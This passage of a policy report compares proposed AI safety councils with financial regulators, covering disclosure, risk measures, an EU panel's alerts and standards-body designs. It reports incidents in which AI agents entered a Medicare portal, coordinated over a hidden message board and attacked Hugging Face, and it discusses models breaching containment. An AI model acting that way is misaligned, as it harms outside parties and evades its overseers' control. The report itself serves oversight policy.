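Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the disclosure took "way too long" (Kobie 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation before giving agencies a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to the blog post *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (Bot Mutiny 2026). OpenAI's explanation may well be true, but a bank makes its regular filings whether or not it thinks its own investigation is complete.

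A duty to report would have solved only part of the problem. OpenAI found the breach while reviewing old test and training runs after the Hugging Face attack, and finding it earlier would have required better monitoring of agents during tests. The clearest delay in reporting was the 29 days between 12 August and the email. A 15-day deadline like California's, if it had applied, would have shortened that delay by about two weeks. The last nine days passed inside the Australian government, whose AI safety institute was among the offices that had to wait.

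Defenders of voluntary disclosure can point out that OpenAI came forward both in Australia and after the Hugging Face attack. It also let METR and Redwood Research, another AI research group, investigate that attack. The two groups reported that about 1,200 agents had found a secret message board and 700 had joined the attack. But OpenAI limited the investigation to 18 days in June and July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked, so outsiders learned much less about the company's conduct than about the agents' behavior.

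California now has the beginnings of a regular filing system. Large developers must periodically send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, according to Cal OES, the state's emergency services office. These summaries are confidential. The public also can't get incident reports through records requests, and the copies legislators receive may be redacted, according to the news site CalMatters (2025).

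A council that collected such information could be as useful in AI as in finance. By September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had all disclosed that their models had entered outside systems without permission. If OpenAI had told a council about the irregular activity it detected in May, the council could have warned the others weeks before the Hugging Face attack.

### Measurement

A bank's capital ratio is its capital divided by its risk-weighted assets. Regulators in different countries use broadly similar definitions, so a financial council can recommend an increase of one percentage point and later check whether banks have made it.

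Frontier AI has no such number. SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for companies' safety disclosures, according to a bill analysis by the California State Assembly. Companies only have to explain whether and how they handle catastrophic risks, so two companies' reports may not be comparable. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. That threshold is clear enough after a disaster, but a council would want to count the smaller failures that come before one. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

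Capital ratios are less objective than they look, however, because they depend on estimates of risk. Suppose a bank has €100 billion in mortgages and €1.4 billion in capital. If the mortgages have a risk weight of 8 percent, they count as €8 billion and the capital ratio is 17.5 percent. If the weight is 14 percent, they count as €14 billion and the ratio falls to 10 percent, even though the bank and its borrowers are the same. The Dutch central bank raised the average weight on mortgages by about this much in 2022. Regulators had managed with a disputed measure for years, and AI testers could probably manage with one too.

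One candidate is the time an expert needs to break a model's safeguards, which the British institute already estimates. A council could recommend a minimum number of hours and ask several teams to check it. But a new attack technique could cut the time from days to minutes even if the model hasn't changed, so the council would have to keep retesting. It would also need other measures for dangers that don't involve an outside attacker. In the Hugging Face case, nobody had to break the safeguards because OpenAI had switched them off for a test.

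### Speed

At their usual pace, financial councils would be much too slow for AI. The European board took years to follow its first housing warnings with recommendations. By contrast, less than a month after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, the company said its upcoming model Astra had reached a critical threshold for cyberattack ability, according to Fortune (2026).

This argument is stronger against slow procedures than against advice. The British institute advised OpenAI week by week, and even the Financial Stability Board finished its AI practices within months. Laws have had more trouble keeping up. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and by the following July there had been a major incident that it didn't cover. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, but the legislature was in the last days of its session.

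*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on SB 53 from the think tank Carnegie Endowment, says that writing rules too early may entrench ineffective policies, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. This favors advice, because it is easier to revise than a law.

Regulators' power to act when advice is ignored is weaker if products change quickly, though. A bank that ignores advice about its mortgages will probably still hold them when the regulator acts, but an AI company may have replaced the model by then. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company facing restrictions could say it had shut down one model and was using another. Regulators would then have to penalize the company for its testing practices, which change more slowly than its products.

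### Competition

A company that delays a model on a council's advice may lose customers to one that doesn't. A Google DeepMind employee, quoted by The Next Web, said that only the leading companies were in a position to ease off and asked, "Do you think xAI would ever slow down voluntarily?" Lehane expects persistent attacks using open-source models, many of them Chinese, that are only months behind the leaders, and he argues that the country will need "really superior models" to fend them off. If he is right, slowing down on a council's advice could harm national security as well as the company's business. His company sells such models, so his argument needs careful examination, but his commercial interest doesn't make it wrong.

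Experience in finance offers little reassurance, because other jurisdictions delayed Basel III after the United States did. Governments also have more control over foreign banks than over foreign models, because a bank usually needs a local license to take deposits, while anyone can download an open model. Even if a council persuaded every large American developer to wait, it would still have little influence over people using models from elsewhere.

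Even so, at least one company has slowed down despite fear of competitors. OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security controls. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold after that. Smaller training runs, research and customer products continued. These pauses are evidence that a developer can tolerate some delay. They don't show that a council's advice can cause one, because no council had publicly asked for them.

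In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing for a pause so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, whose company owns xAI, backed the idea. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause if they approached certain dangers. These positions are compatible because a company may want everyone to pause together but be unwilling to pause alone.

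### Advantages AI has over finance

An advisory council may have advantages in AI that it lacks in banking. A handful of companies build the leading models, so a council could speak to all of their chief executives in a day. It could also follow up on each recommendation in much more detail than a financial council can with thousands of banks. But each refusal to follow a recommendation would matter more, because one large developer can make up a substantial part of the industry.

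The companies also have much of the relevant expertise, so they can quickly understand and carry out a council's advice if it is technically sound. *Trust but Verify* supports letting them design their own safety practices while government bodies check their claims. But it is difficult to find enough experts who are independent of the companies to do the checking. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

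Many of the people building frontier AI say they are worried about it. In July, 1,134 AI insiders asked Washington for a way to slow the race. As many bankers probably would not have asked for restraint in 2006. An AI council would therefore probably have allies inside the companies, as the mine inspectors did. According to The Next Web, Pranav Dixit of Business Insider offers a less flattering interpretation of the executives' statements, which is that OpenAI can advertise its unreleased models' hacking ability and then take credit for slowing them down.

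Governments also buy AI, and could put pressure on companies without a new law by choosing suppliers that follow a council's advice. This would work best on a developer that earns a lot from government contracts and has close competitors. A government that needs the most capable model for its own cyber defense would find it harder to switch suppliers.

### Other comparisons

Some responses to the summer's break-ins imply a need for more than advice. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, likened the Hugging Face attack to a food poisoning outbreak, in which a company withdraws its lettuce while regulators investigate. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety bill, compared AI to national security, where governments plan for an attack before it happens. Representative Ro Khanna wants an AI safety institute that would regulate reinforcement learning, which he blames for the OpenAI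 incident.

These comparisons fit the break-ins better than finance does. An AI agent that enters a stranger's computer can do harm even if every other developer is careful, so the main task is to control how the agent's own developer tests it. A council that watches for trouble spreading between firms is less useful for that task.

Anthropic's comparison of METR's team to bank examiners supports a narrower part of the financial analogy. It concerns methods of supervision, so it can hold even if AI and finance pose different dangers. It also supports giving AI examiners a legal right of entry, which METR doesn't have.

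The financial model applies most directly where AI threatens the financial system. Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr warned in November that trading firms relying on AI could behave like a herd, and that banks might be unable to tell whether a customer had authorized an AI agent to use an account (Reuters, *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*, 2026). In the Federal Reserve's latest survey, 87 percent of contacts named AI as a salient risk to the system. Bank regulators can already write rules for how banks handle these risks.

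## Designs for an AI council, existing and proposed

Bank regulators can write rules for banks that use AI, but not for the companies that build it. Governments, executives and researchers have therefore designed councils for frontier AI. Two exist, and the rest are proposals.

The EU's AI Act created a scientific panel to advise the AI Office, which enforces the act's rules for general-purpose models. The UN General Assembly founded a panel of 40 experts in August 2025. The panel reports every year on AI's capabilities and risks, but the Assembly told it not to prescribe policy.

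The proposals are more ambitious. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a US standards body that would test leading models before release, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The same month, Mehta (2026) described a reporting system for dangerous findings, with safeguards that tighten as models become riskier, in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*. In a 2023 *Foreign Affairs* article, the political scientist Ian Bremmer and DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman suggested an international board modeled on the Financial Stability Board. The table assumes that such a board would use the Financial Stability Board's working methods.

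| | EU scientific panel | UN scientific panel | International board | Hassabis's standards body | Mehta's reporting system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Addressee** | AI Office and national authorities | Governments | Member governments | Companies with frontier models | AI companies and government response teams |
| **Guaranteed access** | Can ask for company documents; the AI Office may refuse | None | What members share | None at first; later a condition of US deployment | None in the pilot |
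| **Duty to reply** | AI Office must decide on each alert | None | None | None specified | None specified |
| **Deadline** | Two weeks | None | None | Review lasts up to 30 days | None specified |
| **Publication** | Opinions, unless confidential | Annual report | Peer reviews | No rule for test results | Safety figures and incident counts |
| **Money and staff** | The Commission pays and provides staff | UN staff | Officials from member countries | Mostly industry money | Government staff and outside experts; funding unspecified |
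| **Link to a binding power** | The Commission may investigate, restrict or fine | None | Members' own laws | None at first; later access to the US market | None until a law is passed |

None of the five designs would require a company to either follow the council's advice or publicly explain why it refused. The US financial council and the European board both have such a rule for regulators, and accident investigators routinely use a similar one. The rule would be easy to add to any of the five designs.

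### The EU panel's alerts

The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026 for renewable two-year terms. Most are academics. Members can't work for an AI developer, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The Commission publishes their declarations of interest.

The panel's main power is to send the AI Office a "qualified alert". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel can do this when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or that the model is capable enough for the act's stricter rules on systemic risk. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure:

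1. **Vote:** A majority of the members (31 if all 60 seats are filled) must support the alert, which has to give reasons.
2. **Decision:** The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to demand information, evaluate the model or request changes from the company. If it asks the panel for more details, the two weeks start only once it has them.
3. **Action:** If the office goes ahead, it informs the board of member states, and three panel members advise the Commission on the measures.
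4. **Closure:** If the office decides against any measures, it closes the alert.

The act says that the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert, so the panel cannot force an investigation. The two-week deadline is far shorter than the 90 days that US financial regulators get. The AI Office doesn't have to tell the panel why it closed an alert, but it must give reasons when it refuses to request documents from a company for the panel. A third of the members must support such a request, and only the few members working on the task can see what the company sends.

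The Commission originally planned a bigger role for the alerts. Bertuzzi (2025) reported for MLex that the Commission intended to rely on them for a year from August 2025, before it had full investigative powers over general-purpose models. But it did not appoint the panel until ten months into that year. An AI company therefore had little reason to fear an alert until shortly before the Commission could investigate on its own initiative.

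The panel has since had some influence. It held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about models that had escaped their developers' control, and then contributed questions to the AI Office's formal requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to list every case in which a model had breached containment, and what they had changed as a result. The AI Office was already pursuing both companies, though, so the panel improved an existing inquiry. By early December there was no public report of a qualified alert.

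The panel is more independent of AI companies than of the AI Office, which it advises. The AI Office and the Commission's research center provide the panel's secretariat, which manages conflicts of interest and must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. Members are paid for tasks that the AI Office requests, but the regulation provides no pay for alerts they prepare on their own initiative, so a member who thinks the office has overlooked a dangerous model may have to prepare the alert unpaid.

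### Who would pay for the tests

Hassabis modeled his standards body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that polices US brokers. Brokerage firms fund it, and the SEC, the US securities regulator, oversees it. The AI version would also get most of its money from industry, and its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

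Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that Hassabis wanted the watchdog to be operating by the end of the year. Companies would at first voluntarily submit their frontier models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The watchdog could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger were serious enough.

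The White House was considering a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop. It would create an independent regulator reporting to the SEC, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a republished Bloomberg article. The plan is not in the table because officials had not settled how to fund the regulator, what tests it would run or what role the SEC would play.

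Companies had a practical reason to welcome a regulator. In June 2026 US export controls had led Anthropic to disable two of its models temporarily, and OpenAI had made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies complained that the government's actions were excessive. Their cases lend some support to the report that officials had held back or rejected unreleased models, although export controls are binding, not advisory. For these companies, the alternative to a standards body was unpredictable intervention, which may help explain why Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella all praised the proposal.

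The administration circulated a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory organization for leading AI companies, but the order stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The September accord instead relies on auditors that the companies hire. Shortly before the signing, Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argued for independent standards and audits instead of a regulator controlled by the White House. The accord provides for audits but not independent standards.

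Industry funding is the most obvious weakness of a body like FINRA. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare it to credit ratings before the 2008 crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds. They want funding for writing the standards to come from outside the industry. AI companies could still pay for shared testing equipment and software, but institutions with a record of serving the public would run the tests.

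Hassabis reasonably argues that the body needs industry money to pay for expensive computing power and for experts whom AI companies also want to hire. Britain's institute has already lost candidates to much higher salaries. The pollution trial in Gujarat suggests that who controls the money may matter more than where it comes from. AI companies could pay a compulsory levy into a central fund that hires the testers, much as large US banks pay for the financial council. Voluntary contributions would be riskier because a company could stop paying after a bad result.

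Putting independent people on the board is a weaker safeguard than it seems. Nguyen and colleagues note that FINRA's public representatives must outnumber those from industry, but critics still worry about the public members' conflicts of interest. In November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to let industry representatives hold the majority, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules Imposed After 1996 SEC Enforcement* (2026). The public majority dates from an enforcement action against FINRA's predecessor. An AI body that copied FINRA's current rules could face the same request after its founders left.

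Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, accepts a limited role for self-regulation but thinks public oversight must cover the rest. He also worries that AI rules could entrench a few established companies. The standards body would exempt models below the frontier, which should help start-ups, but a small company that reached the frontier would face the same tests as Google.

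### Secret findings and unreliable measurements

Nguyen and colleagues expect an AI testing body to become a major target for spies, because it would hold unreleased models from every leading developer. Its reports might also help a foreign army, for example by describing how a model breaks into power stations, whereas the brokers' records that FINRA examines rarely would. Intelligence agencies could take over the work to protect it, but the public would then learn very little. If the body avoided testing for such abilities, the United States might first hear of a dangerous one from an adversary.

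They propose agreeing on three levels of disclosure before the first test: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details for the government. This would improve on the secrecy of the current US framework and preserve some reputational pressure, since a company could not withhold a poor rating by citing the need to keep an attack secret. Hassabis would involve federal agencies and national laboratories in sensitive tests, but does not say who would see the results.

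The body would also need reliable access to models. Companies now grant access release by release, usually under a nondisclosure agreement. Nguyen and colleagues want contracts that tie several years of funding to several years of access, including to models the company uses only internally. A company that shut out the testers would then be openly breaking a contract, whereas today it can decline to renew an invitation.

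Measurement may be harder to fix. Models soon get nearly perfect scores on a benchmark, which then no longer separates safe models from dangerous ones. A certificate can also become outdated when the company updates the model. Hassabis proposes revising the tests about every quarter and eventually writing some that developers have never seen, so they can't train their models to pass them. This would help with cheating and outdated tests, but a new test can still measure the wrong thing.

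He would also use benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models. A company could avoid testing by making its model score just below the threshold. He answers that frontier status would bring prestige, which is plausible for a company seeking investors but less so for one with a dangerous model scheduled for launch. Nguyen and colleagues would certify a company's testing and monitoring processes instead of a particular model's score, though a company can follow a good process and still release a dangerous model. Their design is more honest, because the body would state openly that its early results were provisional.

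Foreign developers are a further difficulty. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* points out that their only reason to submit to American approval would be access to the US market. That access would matter to a company with many American customers, but not to a developer of open models that has none. When Moonshot, a Chinese company, released its powerful Kimi K3 model in July, David Sacks and others had reason to object to American testing. Sacks blamed such competition partly on people who had pushed for government approval of AI models.

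### Safety buffers modeled on bank capital

Mehta's proposal follows financial regulation more closely than the others. It initially covers models that companies use in their own research and operations, where the most capable versions often appear first. Its first part is a reporting channel through which company staff, outside testers or government evaluators would send dangerous findings to a coordinator. The coordinator would pass them to the specialist team for cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, or theft and sabotage. Each team would already have a plan, such as cutting a model off from the network.

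The coordinator could also spot patterns that no single company can see. For example, if the same technique for defeating safeguards worked at two companies within the same period, the coordinator would treat it as a possible danger to the whole industry. A financial council can do the same for banks.

The second part is a set of adjustable safety buffers. A bank with riskier loans has to hold more capital, and a company with a riskier model would have to accept tighter controls and more independent testing. The main measure of risk is

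**Risk = C × A × R**

C is the computing power used to train the model, adjusted for how effectively the developer used it. A is the model's autonomy, and R is its reach, or how many systems and people it could affect. A and R run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest level in the industry. Suppose a model has C = 100 and A = 0.8. In a closed test environment with R = 0.05, it scores 100 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 4. If the company then connects it to many internal systems and R rises to 0.5, the score rises to 40, and the company must maintain much larger buffers.

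A second measure counts hours of testing, giving more weight to testers who are more independent and have better access. In Mehta's illustrative weights, an hour with full access to the model counts five times as much as an hour of using it like an ordinary customer, so 200 hours with full access count twice as much as 500 hours of ordinary use by equally independent testers. A third measure tracks how consistently a model behaves safely under pressure from testers.

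The break-ins of 2026 expose a problem with the first formula. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face from a test environment, where their official reach would have been close to zero. Mehta partly addresses this by setting a small minimum R for powerful models, but the minimum would have to be fairly large to have made a difference in that case. A and R are also relative to the rest of the industry, so if every company's models became twice as autonomous at once, their A scores would stay the same, even though the system is supposed to detect this kind of shared danger. The proposal partly compensates by also tracking dangerous test results and rapid gains on standard tasks.

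These signals would feed into an index of how fast the whole industry is advancing. When the index rose quickly, the coordinator would have to decide publicly whether to tighten everyone's buffers. Mehta compares the index to the credit gap in banking, which is not an encouraging precedent because the gap explained so little of what countries decided. He would still let the coordinator depart from the index, since it is meant to force a reasoned public decision. It might do that, but only if somebody objected to poor reasons.

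Mehta also addresses the objection that ratios and buffers could seem more precise than the underlying estimates justify. He replies that a pilot would test the measures before anyone relied on them, with exercises that measure how fast teams respond to simulated incidents. To stop companies from choosing flattering estimates, he would publish each company's own figure next to one calculated by a standard method. Basel III uses a similar check, which limits how far a bank's own models can reduce its capital requirement. The proposal has no experimental results yet.

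The choice of host is also awkward. Mehta suggests that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers US export controls, could receive the reports, with technical help from the US testing center. Neither has the power to demand them, and after the events of June 2026, a company might hesitate to volunteer a dangerous finding to an export-control agency. Mehta recognizes that a government could misuse such a system to pressure companies or spy on them. He proposes legal limits on how it could use the data and an expiration date for its powers unless legislators renew them.

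### An international board

The Canadian government now backs Bremmer and Suleyman's idea and is promoting a Technology Stability Board for AI. Its prime minister, Mark Carney, chaired the Financial Stability Board from 2011 to 2018. By September 2026 his AI minister, Evan Solomon, had discussed a safety organization with foreign counterparts, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). Karadeglija's *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent* (2026) reports that Solomon called the need for the board urgent on 3 December. Several European advocacy groups and researchers have asked EU leaders to support the plan, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

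Few governments could yet turn such a board's advice into binding rules for AI developers. Membership is another problem, because a board limited to the G7 would agree more easily but would exclude China, which belongs to the Financial Stability Board and produces the strongest open models. China has called for a global organization open to every country. The UN panel has broader legitimacy than a G7 board would, but it can only inform governments. An international board could use the panel's reports as a shared account of the risks while its own members debated what to do.

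### A 30-day delay under three designs

Suppose an expert finds signs that a company's new model can help criminals disable hospital networks. The company plans to release the model in 30 days, but a council wants the company to wait 60 days while it repairs the safeguards.

The EU panel can't send this advice to the company with any legal effect, so it has to go through the AI Office. The timetable depends on whether the panel already has enough evidence:

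| Day | The panel has the evidence | The panel needs company documents |
|---|---|---|
| **3** | A majority votes for an alert | A third of the members support a request for documents |
| **17** | Deadline for the AI Office to decide on the alert | Deadline for the AI Office to decide on the request |
| **27** | | The company sends the documents |
| **30** | Planned release | A majority votes for an alert as the model is released |
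| **44** | | Deadline for the AI Office to decide on the alert |

The regulation sets the two-week periods, while the time for votes and the company's reply is assumed. In the first case, the AI Office has at least 13 days before the launch to start an evaluation or ask the company to wait. The company has good reason to listen, because the Commission can restrict the model and impose fines. In the second case, customers already use the model, so the advice to delay has become a question of whether to withdraw it. In either case, the AI Office could also close the alert, and the panel would have no right to know why.

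Under Hassabis's plan, the standards body might receive the model on day 0 and report the danger by day 10. In the voluntary phase, the company can still release the model on day 30. It probably will if, as in the earlier example, waiting would cost it $50 million and it expects refusing to wait to cost $35 million. The standards body could make a delay more likely by persuading competitors to wait too, although an agreement among competitors to hold back products might raise antitrust questions. Officials could also use export controls, but the company would then be responding to the controls rather than the advice.

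In the mandatory phase, the company could not deploy the model in the United States until the model passed. A company that fixed the flaw in a week could launch on time, while one that couldn't might wait for months, though it could still release the model in other countries on day 30. The company would also need a way to challenge a mistaken result, which the proposal does not provide. MetLife's successful lawsuit against the US financial council suggests that a company would look for one.

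Mehta's system would not stop the public release, because its first phase covers only internal use. Suppose the company also planned to give the model control of its own research agents on day 30. The expert's report would go to the coordinator and then to the cyber team, whose plan might already require a 30-day wait after such a finding. The company would have accepted that rule before knowing which model it would delay, so nobody would have to negotiate it as a launch approached.

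That is an advantage over last-minute advice, but the company could break its promise without penalty because the pilot would be voluntary. It could also change the promise beforehand. Mehta points out that Anthropic's early safety policy included commitments to pause, which a 2026 revision replaced with roadmaps and risk reports.
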